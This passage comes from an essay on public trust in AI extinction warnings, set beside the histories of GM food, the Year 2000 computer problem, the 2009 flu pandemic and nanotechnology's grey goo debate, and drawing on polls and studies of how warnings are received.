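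Everyday behaviour is even harder to interpret. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 48% of daily users were worried. Even a thoroughly frightened person might keep using a chatbot, because quitting alone would do almost nothing to prevent extinction and would deprive them of a useful tool. Support for rules that would bind everyone is a better test of this fear, because nobody would have to give something up alone.

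## Genetically modified food: promises distrusted, product feared

The September 2026 polls show both fear of AI and distrust of its makers, but not how these attitudes arose or how long they will last. The European dispute over genetically modified (GM) food is old enough to help answer both questions. Scientists have inserted or altered genes in GM crops, for example so that a plant survives weedkiller. Between 1996 and 2004, many Europeans feared food made from these crops and distrusted the companies that promised benefits from it.

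### From mad cow disease to a moratorium

British shoppers at first took GM food calmly. Vegetarian cheese made using modified yeast went on sale in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–6. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for the British Parliament, trace the end of this calm to two unrelated events in 1996. In March the health minister announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had appeared in humans, most likely from beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. Then the first cargoes of North American soya and maize arrived with GM and ordinary crops mixed together, which made it hard for food companies to label their products.

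In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company that had developed much of the modified soya, spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press. Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* had warned that reassurance might create fears that people did not already have. Monsanto presented the advertisements as an invitation to public debate, but Monbiot (1998), in *counter spun*, called the campaign "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge".

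Monsanto's own polling, leaked to Greenpeace, showed growing opposition to GM food. According to BioWorld, the share of people who found it unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. The Independent's *Focus* put opposition at 44% before the campaign and 51% after it. If the 44% dates from just before the advertisements appeared, about half of the rise had already happened. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* notes that the launch also coincided with an article by Prince Charles against GM food. The campaign failed to win the public over, but these figures can't show that it turned anyone against GM food.

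That August Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute, said on television that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter from about 20 scientists who supported his work, and GM food led the national news for more than a week. The *Daily Mirror* called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate "Frankenstein food" and it was safe.

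Durant and Lindsey found that science and technology correspondents wrote no more than 15% of the news reports at any stage of the debate. Political journalists wrote the largest share. Early in 1999, before the coverage peaked, as many as a quarter of articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or a related term. Durant and Lindsey treat this as strong confirmation that the BSE crisis helped to set off the debate. It shows that journalists made the connection early, but not how many of their readers did.

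The European Union had authorised no new GM products since April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers established a de facto moratorium. Supermarkets and food manufacturers were meanwhile removing GM ingredients from their products. The effects reached North America, where Monsanto dropped its plans for GM wheat in May 2004. Many farmers there had feared they could not sell it in Europe or Japan, according to RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004).

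### A national debate and a survey that disagreed

The British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It included about 675 public meetings and a questionnaire that drew 36,553 responses. The journalist McCarthy reported that 86% of respondents were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 93% thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did. The industry's trade body objected that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but the chairman of the debate denied this.

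The official evaluators concluded that participants were more negative than the wider public. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes a separate opinion survey they commissioned to check. MORI interviewed 1,363 people just after the debate, and 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Part of the gap between that 36% and the 86% of participants who were unhappy about eating GM food comes from the questions, since a person can be unhappy about eating something without opposing it. But people who give up an evening for a meeting on GM food are also likely to have strong views about it. Anyone who judges public reaction to an AI warning from the replies to a viral post has the same problem.

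The organisers had also recruited 77 people to reflect a cross-section of the population. They met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. They became more opposed as they learnt more. This counts against the idea that ignorance explains the opposition, although the group was small and there was no control group.

Ipsos' *GM Food* sets the 2003 survey beside earlier British polls:

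| Date of poll | Support GM food | Neither | Oppose GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| June 1998 | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| February 2003 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| June 2003 | 14% | 33% | 46% |
| July–September 2003 | 13% | 39% | 36% |

The pollsters changed the wording slightly after 1998, and the first poll was for Greenpeace, so small differences between polls mean little. But half of the respondents already opposed GM food in December 1996, well before Monsanto's advertisements or the Frankenstein headlines. During 2003 opposition fell by 20 points, but support did not recover. Most of the people who stopped opposing GM food seem to have ended up with no view either way.

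Other answers suggest that attitudes softened less. In the last survey, 31% agreed that the idea of GM food filled them with dread, up from 24% in summer 2002, though MORI asked only 296 people the question that time.

### Fear that fades and benefits that don't return

*The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) uses data on British attitudes from before, during and after the heavy media coverage of spring 1999. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell again afterwards, much as the amplification framework predicts. Perceived benefits fell and did not recover. Trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public did not change.

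Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent. Their paper appeared only three years after the event, which is early to call a change permanent, but the flat support in the 2003 polls is consistent with their description. Because the whole country was exposed to the coverage, there was no unexposed group for comparison, and something else could have changed people's minds at the same time.

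The result matters for AI because researchers would have missed the lasting damage if they had asked only how risky GM food was. They might have concluded that the public had got over the scare.

### Reasoning from how institutions had behaved

The best evidence on why people were so ready to believe the worst comes from *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), the report of the PABE project. The researchers ran 55 focus groups, 11 each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and compared what ordinary citizens said with what officials, companies and campaigners believed about them.

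Participants knew little about genetic techniques, but most of their concerns rested on everyday knowledge rather than mistakes about the science. They knew, for instance, that bees fly from field to field and that people do not follow rules perfectly. Above all, they reasoned from how companies and regulators had handled earlier risks. They regarded BSE as a typical case of official behaviour and expected the same institutions to behave that way again.

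They did not demand zero risk, and they took it for granted that science could not foresee every effect of a new technology, but they distrusted official denials of uncertainty. Monsanto's chief, Robert Shapiro, eventually acknowledged something similar to an audience in London. "Our confidence in biotechnology has been widely seen as arrogance and condescension," he said, as quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *genetically modified food debate*.

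The focus groups also distrusted promises about GM crops, much as some people dismiss AI warnings as hype. Participants thought better health and less pesticide were worthy aims, but doubted that GM crops would deliver them. They saw companies' claims that the technology could "feed the world" as a manipulative marketing ploy. Similarly, in the 2003 MORI survey, 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries, but only 13% supported GM food.

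The focus groups used much the same arguments in all five countries, although the controversy was far more intense in some than in others. The arguments also changed little between September 1998 and October 1999, while the British and French disputes intensified. This makes it harder to blame the press for people's reasoning. But focus groups can't measure how common a view is, and the researchers had to decide which remarks counted as the same argument.

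### Whether distrust caused the fear

Europeans may have feared GM food because they had stopped trusting those in charge. Moore, a public policy scholar whose work appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, attributes much of the resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events unrelated to genetic engineering. On this account, Europeans learned from BSE to distrust official assurances about food, and GM food was the next product to come with such assurances.

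Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of data on the British public to test the opposite possibility, that people first form a general feeling that GM food is good or bad, and this feeling then influences their answers about risks, benefits and regulators. Someone who finds the idea of altered food repellent would tend to say that the regulator is doing a poor job without having looked into what it does. The data fitted this account better. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust reflects how acceptable people find GM food, and that general feeling explains much of why the separate judgements are connected.

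Statistical models of survey answers can't fully settle which came first, but other findings support the same conclusion. Trust stayed level in 1999 while perceived risk rose and fell, so a change in trust cannot have caused that swing. In a later British survey, Mallinson (2018) found that trust in institutions had only a minor influence on acceptance of GM food. In 2003, MORI found that 55% of people lacked confidence in the government's regulation of GM food and 31% said GM food filled them with dread, so at least 24% lacked confidence without reporting dread.

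All of this is stronger evidence about why fear of GM food varied among British people than about why Britain as a whole resisted it. Everyone in Britain had lived through the BSE crisis. If the crisis lowered everyone's trust, it could have made the whole population more fearful and still explain very little of the difference between individuals.

Comparing countries is one way to look for such a shared cause. *Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) combined surveys from 1996–97 in Europe and the United States with an analysis of press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. The surveys predate the Pusztai affair, so the headlines of 1999 cannot explain any differences between the European and American responses. But Europe and the United States also differ in farming, food and politics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of trust.

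The two explanations lead to different advice. If distrust causes fear, a more independent and open regulator should reduce it. If trust follows from attitudes to the product, improving the regulator's image will do little until people have some reason to like the product. A November 1999 survey reported in *Biotechnology and the European public* fits the second explanation fairly well, because Europeans increasingly opposed GM food but still supported medical uses of biotechnology. Participants in the PABE groups, however, liked medical uses partly because they thought medicines were better tested and regulated. Their opinions of the product and of its managers were linked, and either could have shaped the other.

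Under either explanation, a publicity campaign is unlikely to help much. Marris and colleagues argued that institutions would have to earn trust by behaving consistently for a long time and across many fields, including admitting past errors and punishing mismanagement heavily. GM Nation? was partly an attempt at this kind of openness, but Rowe and colleagues found that it had only a minor influence on policy, as participants had suspected it would. A consultation with so little effect may even confirm people's doubts about the institution that held it.

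### When the seller also raises the alarm

In the dispute over GM food, companies promised benefits and denied danger, while opposing campaigners warned of harm. A shopper who distrusted Monsanto could therefore simply conclude that the promises were false and the danger was real. Distrusting the company's message and distrusting those managing the hazard both made people more afraid.

AI companies issue warnings as well as promises. Distrust of the companies leads people to dismiss those warnings as hype, but fear of the technology makes the same warnings easier to believe. The GM record cannot show which effect is larger, because no GM company warned the public that its seeds might cause human extinction.

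The lesson about past behaviour still applies despite this difference. Amodei's complaint about a decades-old "crisis of trust" is close to what the PABE groups said about food. If people judge AI companies by what technology firms and governments did before, a single warning, however carefully worded, will do little to change their opinion of the speaker.

The lesson about candour only partly applies to AI. The PABE findings suggest that institutions should admit uncertainty, and AI companies do this far more than Monsanto did. Yet Trent reads their admissions as marketing, much as Monbiot read Monsanto's invitation to a debate. The researchers also advised institutions to explain how uncertainty had affected their decisions. Focus group participants wanted to know what plans existed if something went wrong and who would be responsible. When a company warns of extinction but keeps training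 larger models, people can fairly ask what the warning changed. Amodei's offer to let in outside evaluators is a partial answer.

It is less clear whether the perceived benefits of AI would suffer as those of GM food did in 1999. In the MORI survey, 34% of respondents saw no benefit to themselves from GM food, so they had nothing to weigh against the bad news. Most American adults have used an AI tool and can judge its usefulness. They may also judge its risks separately from its benefits. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Exploring the structure of attitudes toward genetically modified food*, found that perceived risks and benefits can be treated as independent dimensions, so one person may rate both highly. In 2003, 56% of the British public said they had mixed feelings about GM food.

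The promoters of nanotechnology set out to avoid the fate of GM food, but their problem was closer to AI's, because the same forecasts made their technology sound both wonderful and terrible.

### What the safety of GM food implies

*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) notes that scientific assessments have found no unique risks from GM crops and foods. In February 2002 the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, reported no evidence that GM crops had harmed people. The *Daily Telegraph* still ran the headline "Fears for babies from GM milk". *GM food* (Gilland, 2002), an opinion piece, blamed the Royal Society for emphasising hypothetical dangers in order to improve its standing with the public. A warning can thus look self-serving to someone who thinks it unfounded, even when it comes from scientists with no product to sell.

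The companies were right, then, that approved GM foods were safe to eat, although they had an obvious interest in saying so. The 93% who thought profit drove the technology may well have been right too. A speaker's motive is a reason to look for better evidence, and here that evidence supported the companies. But the GM case also counts against treating widespread public fear of AI as a sign that the danger is real.

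The expert consensus also covers only the safety of particular products that regulators had examined, and the public was worried about more than that. The PABE participants asked who profits from GM crops, who decided to introduce them and whether shoppers had a fair choice. Someone could accept every safety assessment and still object to how GM food reached the shops. Similarly, proof that a given AI model was safe would not settle who should control the technology.

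The alarm about GM food does not show how the alarm about AI will turn out. Superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can test it as scientists could test an approved soya bean. Most experts in the GM dispute were reassuring, but experts are divided over AI, and some of the most worried are building it. BSE is also a precedent, and it was a real danger to humans.

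## The Year 2000 computer problem and the 2009 influenza: alarms judged afterwards

GM companies told the public that their products were safe, whereas in the 1990s much of the computer industry warned that computers would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999 and charged to repair them. The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, therefore resembles an AI company's warning more closely than the GM dispute does. People still disagree about whether the Y2K warning was true, even though the date has passed.

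### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s often stored years as two digits because computer storage was very expensive. The New York Review of Books explained the resulting problem with the example of a bank loan. The computer works out how many years have passed by subtracting the year of the loan from the current year. For a loan made in 1995, this gives 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, which is correct, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000, when the answer should be 5. The program might then stop, or carry on and produce further errors.

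Similar mistakes had already happened. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, mentions Mary Bandar, an American born in 1888. In 1992, when she was 104, she was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her age had been calculated from the last two digits of each year (92 − 88 = 4).

Programmers could cure the fault by storing all four digits of the year. A cheaper method, called windowing, only postponed the problem. It kept two digits and had the program read, for instance, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory machinery, were harder to deal with because firms often did not know which of them used dates. The food company Kraft had to test 832 industrial controllers to find roughly three faulty ones. About 10% of the controllers used dates in some way, and 4% of those had a fault.

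Nobody knows what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the higher figure came from a journalist at Newsweek.

### Who raised the alarm

Engineers were the first to warn about the Year 2000 problem. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in 1993. In a Columbia Engineering oral history, he remembers that people laughed at him at first and later called him a fearmonger. He also had something to gain by then, since he had co-written a book advising businesses on the problem, and a stock index named after him began trading in 1997.

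Governments then issued warnings too. President Clinton told an audience in 1998 that the Year 2000 problem was not "one of the summer movies where you can close your eyes", according to The Conversation. That June, Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, as quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999).

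Consultants made some of the most specific forecasts. Forrester, a research firm, predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT. Thomas led international Y2K services at Deloitte, a consultancy. It had so much work from General Motors in Europe that it hired an aircraft hangar to house its staff. He defends the repairs but admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent to sell things. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to replace it.

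### What Americans expected

Gallup (1999) asked Americans the same questions five times in the last thirteen months.

| Date of poll | Had heard a great deal about Y2K | Expected major problems | Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% | 39% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% | 36% |
| November 1999 | 70% | 12% | 40% |
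| December 1999 | 67% | 7% | 42% |

An earlier poll, Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998), found that 48% expected major problems. It did not offer "no problems" as an answer, so the later fall to 34% may be partly due to the wording.

Alarm about Y2K fell while attention to it rose. Peter Sandman, an adviser on risk communication, had thought in *Y2K* (1999) that concern could only grow as the date approached. The amplification framework also allows for concern to grow under such heavy coverage. *Public response to Y2K* (MacGregor, 2003), a chapter in a book on the framework, describes newspaper predictions that ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to the failure of electricity, telephones and food distribution. The chapter's title includes both "social amplification" and "risk adaptation", and the second phrase fits the Gallup figures better.

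One likely reason for the fall is that people trusted those in charge of the repairs. Gallup (1999) found in August that most Americans had confidence in the preparations of government and large companies. Campaigners who wanted households to prepare complained that federal public relations had made the public lose interest (Utne Reader's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest*). The news people heard was also increasingly about progress. By contrast, AI companies' warnings have not come with steady reports that somebody is fixing the problem.

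Stockpiling rose even as alarm fell. The two are compatible, because bottled water is cheap and keeps well, so someone who thinks disaster unlikely can still sensibly buy some. Fewer people may have stockpiled than the table suggests, since only about 20% mentioned food or water when Gallup asked what they planned without reading them a list.

### Why so little broke

Within twelve hours of midnight on the US mainland, officials were answering questions about whether the Y2K predictions had been overblown. John Koskinen, who ran the government's Y2K effort, replied that telecommunications and financial systems "would simply have not functioned" without the work (UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000)).

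The Senate committee agreed that the spending had been necessary, given what it knew in 1998 and early 1999. Tests had shown that some of the dangers were real. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same thing at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. According to Thomas, the US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering.

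The economist John Quiggin had argued before 2000 that the problem was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concluded that most of the money spent on it was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and travellers were warned to avoid the country over the new year, yet it had no serious trouble. Many small firms and schools that had done little to prepare also opened as usual in January. Quiggin thought most organisations should have protected their critical systems and otherwise waited to repair whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure".

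He also argued that the evidence was available in time. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them badly prepared, and no critical system failed. Gartner, another consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. By that ratio, no critical failures in 1999 meant none should be expected in 2000. The argument is good against expecting widespread collapse but weaker against making repairs, because the calm of 1999 was partly the result of repairs. It also has little bearing on equipment that would malfunction only at midnight.

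Defenders reply that countries like Italy benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and software tools had cut the price of a repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin answered that this is hard to reconcile with the original claim that every device needed individual checking, and that if waiting worked so well, Australia should have waited too. The second argument holds only if other countries act first, because the tools would not have existed if every country had waited.

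Italy spent $97 per telephone line on the Year 2000 problem in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States, according to IDC figures that Thomas reproduces. Telephone lines are a rough stand-in for the number of digital systems. But Americans had already been spending for years, and IDC estimated their total cost at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line overall. Italy is therefore a fair test of whether a much smaller and later effort was enough, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened with no effort.

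### The failures on record

The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures, though it could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K caused it. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and 20 small towns reported problems. More than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. The United States had many failures too, despite its spending. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware.

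So the fault was real, and it did more damage than most people noticed. Bennett said that many people abroad had kept quiet about failures out of embarrassment (Deseret News, 2000). But nearly all of these failures were small and staff fixed them quickly, as Quiggin would have predicted. Even the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, reported that over 70% of companies had suffered Y2K faults before the date and that the public had noticed almost none of them.

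The most serious recorded case counts against Quiggin's argument. A computer system used by nine British hospitals calculated pregnant women's ages wrongly from January 2000, so laboratories gave more than 150 of them incorrect Down's syndrome risk assessments. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. "Fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure and the harm is reversible. A leap-year error on 31 December 1996 had also shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment, although Quiggin had supposed that earlier leap-year errors must have been trivial because nobody publicised them.

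Some of the defenders' evidence is poor too. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns after midnight, but the news story he relied on is no longer online. The Senate committee recorded only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process some satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Embedded chips caused the most dramatic fears, and the forecasts about them were badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the early spending may therefore have been reasonable when organisations committed to it, but some of the later spending was not. The records are too sparse to determine how much of the spending was reasonable.

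### Exaggeration without a plot

Quiggin thought most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, but he rejected the hype reading that consultants invented the problem for money. Consultants amplified and exploited an existing concern, he wrote, but they did not lobby much for it. He put more weight on the incentives of ordinary managers. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if all went well and all the blame if it did not, possibly in court. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because a quiet new year would look like success.

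This also weakens a popular defence of the spending. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, argued that boards of directors would never have let companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). But auditors were demanding proof of compliance and lawyers were looking for someone to sue, so a board could have good reasons to approve even wasteful repairs.

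A small group of writers who predicted the end of civilisation also helped, without meaning to, to exaggerate the Year 2000 problem. Compared with them, supporters of huge repair programmes could see themselves as moderates and treat sceptics as the opposite extreme. An AI warning could become exaggerated in a similar way, even if nobody lied and no marketing department was involved.

### How a successful warning comes to look false

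Bayes' theorem shows why a quiet night settled so little. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone was undecided and gave a 50% chance that the danger was serious. If it was serious but the repairs were good, a quiet night had a 90% chance of happening. If it was never serious, a quiet night was certain. After the quiet night, the chance that the danger had been serious is:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

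Belief has barely moved from 50%. The outcome in a place that made no repairs would be much more informative. If a serious fault gave such a place only a 10% chance of a quiet night, then a quiet night would lower belief to 9% by the same calculation. But if other people's repairs raised that chance to 60%, belief would fall only to 38%. The dispute over Italy is largely about which of these figures is closer to the truth.

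The public has moved much further than 50% to 47%.

| Date | Pollster | Favourable to the warnings | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 1999 | Gallup | Necessary precautions: 59% | Unnecessary overreactions: 38% |
| 2 January 2000 | CBS News | Few problems because of the repairs: 63% | Problems not serious to begin with: 32% |
| January 2024 | YouGov | Serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | Exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

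The first row comes from Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) and the second from CBS News' *Poll* (2000). The questions differ, and YouGov surveyed people aged 30 and over, some of whom were small children in 1999, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 63% to 14%. Among people who remembered being concerned, only 25% said effective management had solved a serious problem.

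No major discovery explains the change in opinion. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin complained in *Y2K* that almost no serious research had evaluated the problem or the response. He also thought that few people had changed their minds, which may be true of the experts but does not fit these polls. A plausible explanation is that people remember the quiet night better than the repairs, most of which they never saw. They also seem to forget their own preparations. About a quarter of Americans told CBS News that they had stocked up on food or water, but in 2024 only 7% remembered their families stockpiling supplies.

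The same public moved from something like the catastrophe reading of Y2K towards something like the hype reading after the danger had passed, largely without new evidence.

### The 2009 influenza

The dispute over the H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, was more directly about motive. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June 2009, and governments bought vaccine in bulk. The illness turned out milder for most people than officials had feared. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report by the British politician Paul Flynn. The Assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear, and raised the allegation that drug companies had influenced the major decisions.

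The suspicion had some basis. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and some scientists who had helped write its earlier pandemic guidance had worked for manufacturers. This was evidence that companies had an opportunity to influence WHO, but not that they had done so.

A committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reviewed WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It did criticise WHO for its secrecy, poor procedures on conflicts of interest and inconsistent descriptions of pandemics. A determined sceptic could discount the finding because WHO had convened the committee, but a report meant to protect WHO would probably have contained less criticism.

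Even the mildness of the 2009 pandemic later became less certain. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. Anyone who had called the pandemic a false alarm in 2010 would have had to reconsider.

### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

People who conclude that a warning was false might take less notice of the next one. In the Bayesian example about speakers, each false alarm should raise the listener's estimate of how often that speaker warns without cause. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, but nobody appears to have measured how common this is. The better evidence on the effect of false alarms comes from tornadoes, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether they were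 right.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. More people died where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, after adjusting for other differences.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different conclusion using four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a county's actual rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Residents' guesses at the rate were also unrelated to the actual figure. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would protect themselves.

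Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties but could not see whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous in ways their adjustments missed. Lim and colleagues surveyed people directly, but people may not act during a warning the way they say they do. The survey found that residents do not know the local false alarm rate, which counts against the idea that false alarms breed complacency, though people could still react to a few memorable ones. A false alarm may well do some harm, but it would be rash to assume that one mistaken warning about AI would discredit the next. Tornado forecasters also have nothing to sell, so neither study tests how people respond to a false alarm that already looks like marketing.

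### No date, no agreed repair and no verdict

Y2K had a known deadline, and engineers could see what would happen by setting a computer's clock forward, but they have no such test for a superintelligence.

The repair was also clearly defined. In January 1997 the British standards body published four rules for handling dates, and a system either met them or did not. No comparable rules define an aligned AI. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which is a very different problem from a shortage of programmers.

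"Fix on failure" is a reasonable policy for many faults in today's AI, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, provided that users notice them. But people who warn about alignment claim that nobody could correct the worst failure. Quiggin himself wanted vigorous work on critical systems, so his argument about Y2K counts against precautions here only if they are wrong about that. Nor could anyone learn afterwards by comparing countries, as with Italy after Y2K, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would not spare the countries that had prepared.

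The passing of time would not settle the matter either. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, one that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and the other that it has no chance. If the decade passes safely, their belief in the first view falls only from 50% to 47%, by the same calculation used for the quiet night in 2000. Critics who already call past AI warnings false alarms therefore need to point to a warning that predicted something specific by a date that has passed, because the absence of a disaster is not enough.

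## Nanotechnology: great promise and great danger from the same forecast

Nanotechnology is the making of things at the scale of atoms and molecules. The most famous forecast about it described machines that would build with single atoms and copy themselves. As with the forecast of superintelligence, the same ability accounts for both the hopes and the fears. Unlike Y2K, this forecast had no date after which people could argue about the result, and neither the wonders nor the disaster it described has arrived.

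### One machine, two futures

Drexler called these machines assemblers in his popular book *Engines Of Creation* (1986). They would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond, and so build almost anything without pollution. In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) lists near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system among the benefits Drexler foresaw.

The assemblers had to copy themselves because one alone would be too slow to be useful. Suppose an assembler places a million atoms a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single machine would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble one. But if the assembler consists of a billion atoms, it can build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy can do the same. After ten hours, the number of assemblers has doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. In under 16 hours they weigh more than a kilogram,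 and with unlimited material and nothing to stop them, they would outweigh the Earth within two days.

Drexler warned that such machines could "spread like blowing pollen, replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust". People in the field called this danger the grey goo problem.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the danger famous. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he recalled that Drexler's book had at first calmed him, because a future of abundance seemed to be on its way. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy now believed that somebody could build Drexler's machines, and when he reread the book he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

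Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and he wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. He also complained that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers", whereas critics who read AI warnings as hype now assume that publicizing the dangers is profitable.

### How funders kept the promise and dropped the machines

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, began spending almost half a billion dollars a year in 2001. According to Open Philanthropy (2014), a charitable funder, the vision of general-purpose molecular manufacturing seems to have inspired the programme at first. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that politicians still thought they were investing in that vision, while an industry spokesman dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies.

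Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* says scientists avoided the field because they did not want the public to expect medical miracles they could not yet see how to build, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is one side's account, but Open Philanthropy also found that many scientists stayed away because being associated with speculation and alarm could damage their careers.

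Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of the national programme, made the scientific case against assemblers. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need fingers too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an exchange of letters that Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and would position whole molecules, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler then described a miniature factory that used conveyors and no water. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction other than the intended one.

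Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of those who did were deeply worried.

Both men had something to gain. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, and the Foresight Institute accused Smalley of dismissing Joy's fears to protect government funding. Drexler wanted a coordinated programme to develop his own design. He argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that neglecting it would amount to unilateral disarmament. His warning was also an argument for funding the thing he warned about, and critics say much the same of AI companies. These motives are not evidence of whether the chemistry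 would work, and The New Atlantis judged that the exchange had not settled that question.

In practice the funders' view won. In a 2004 report for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which already existed and which people might breathe in. Drexler narrowed his warning that June. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, though runaway ones remained theoretically possible. He had described desktop factories without free-roaming machines as early as 1992, but people remembered the frightening version.

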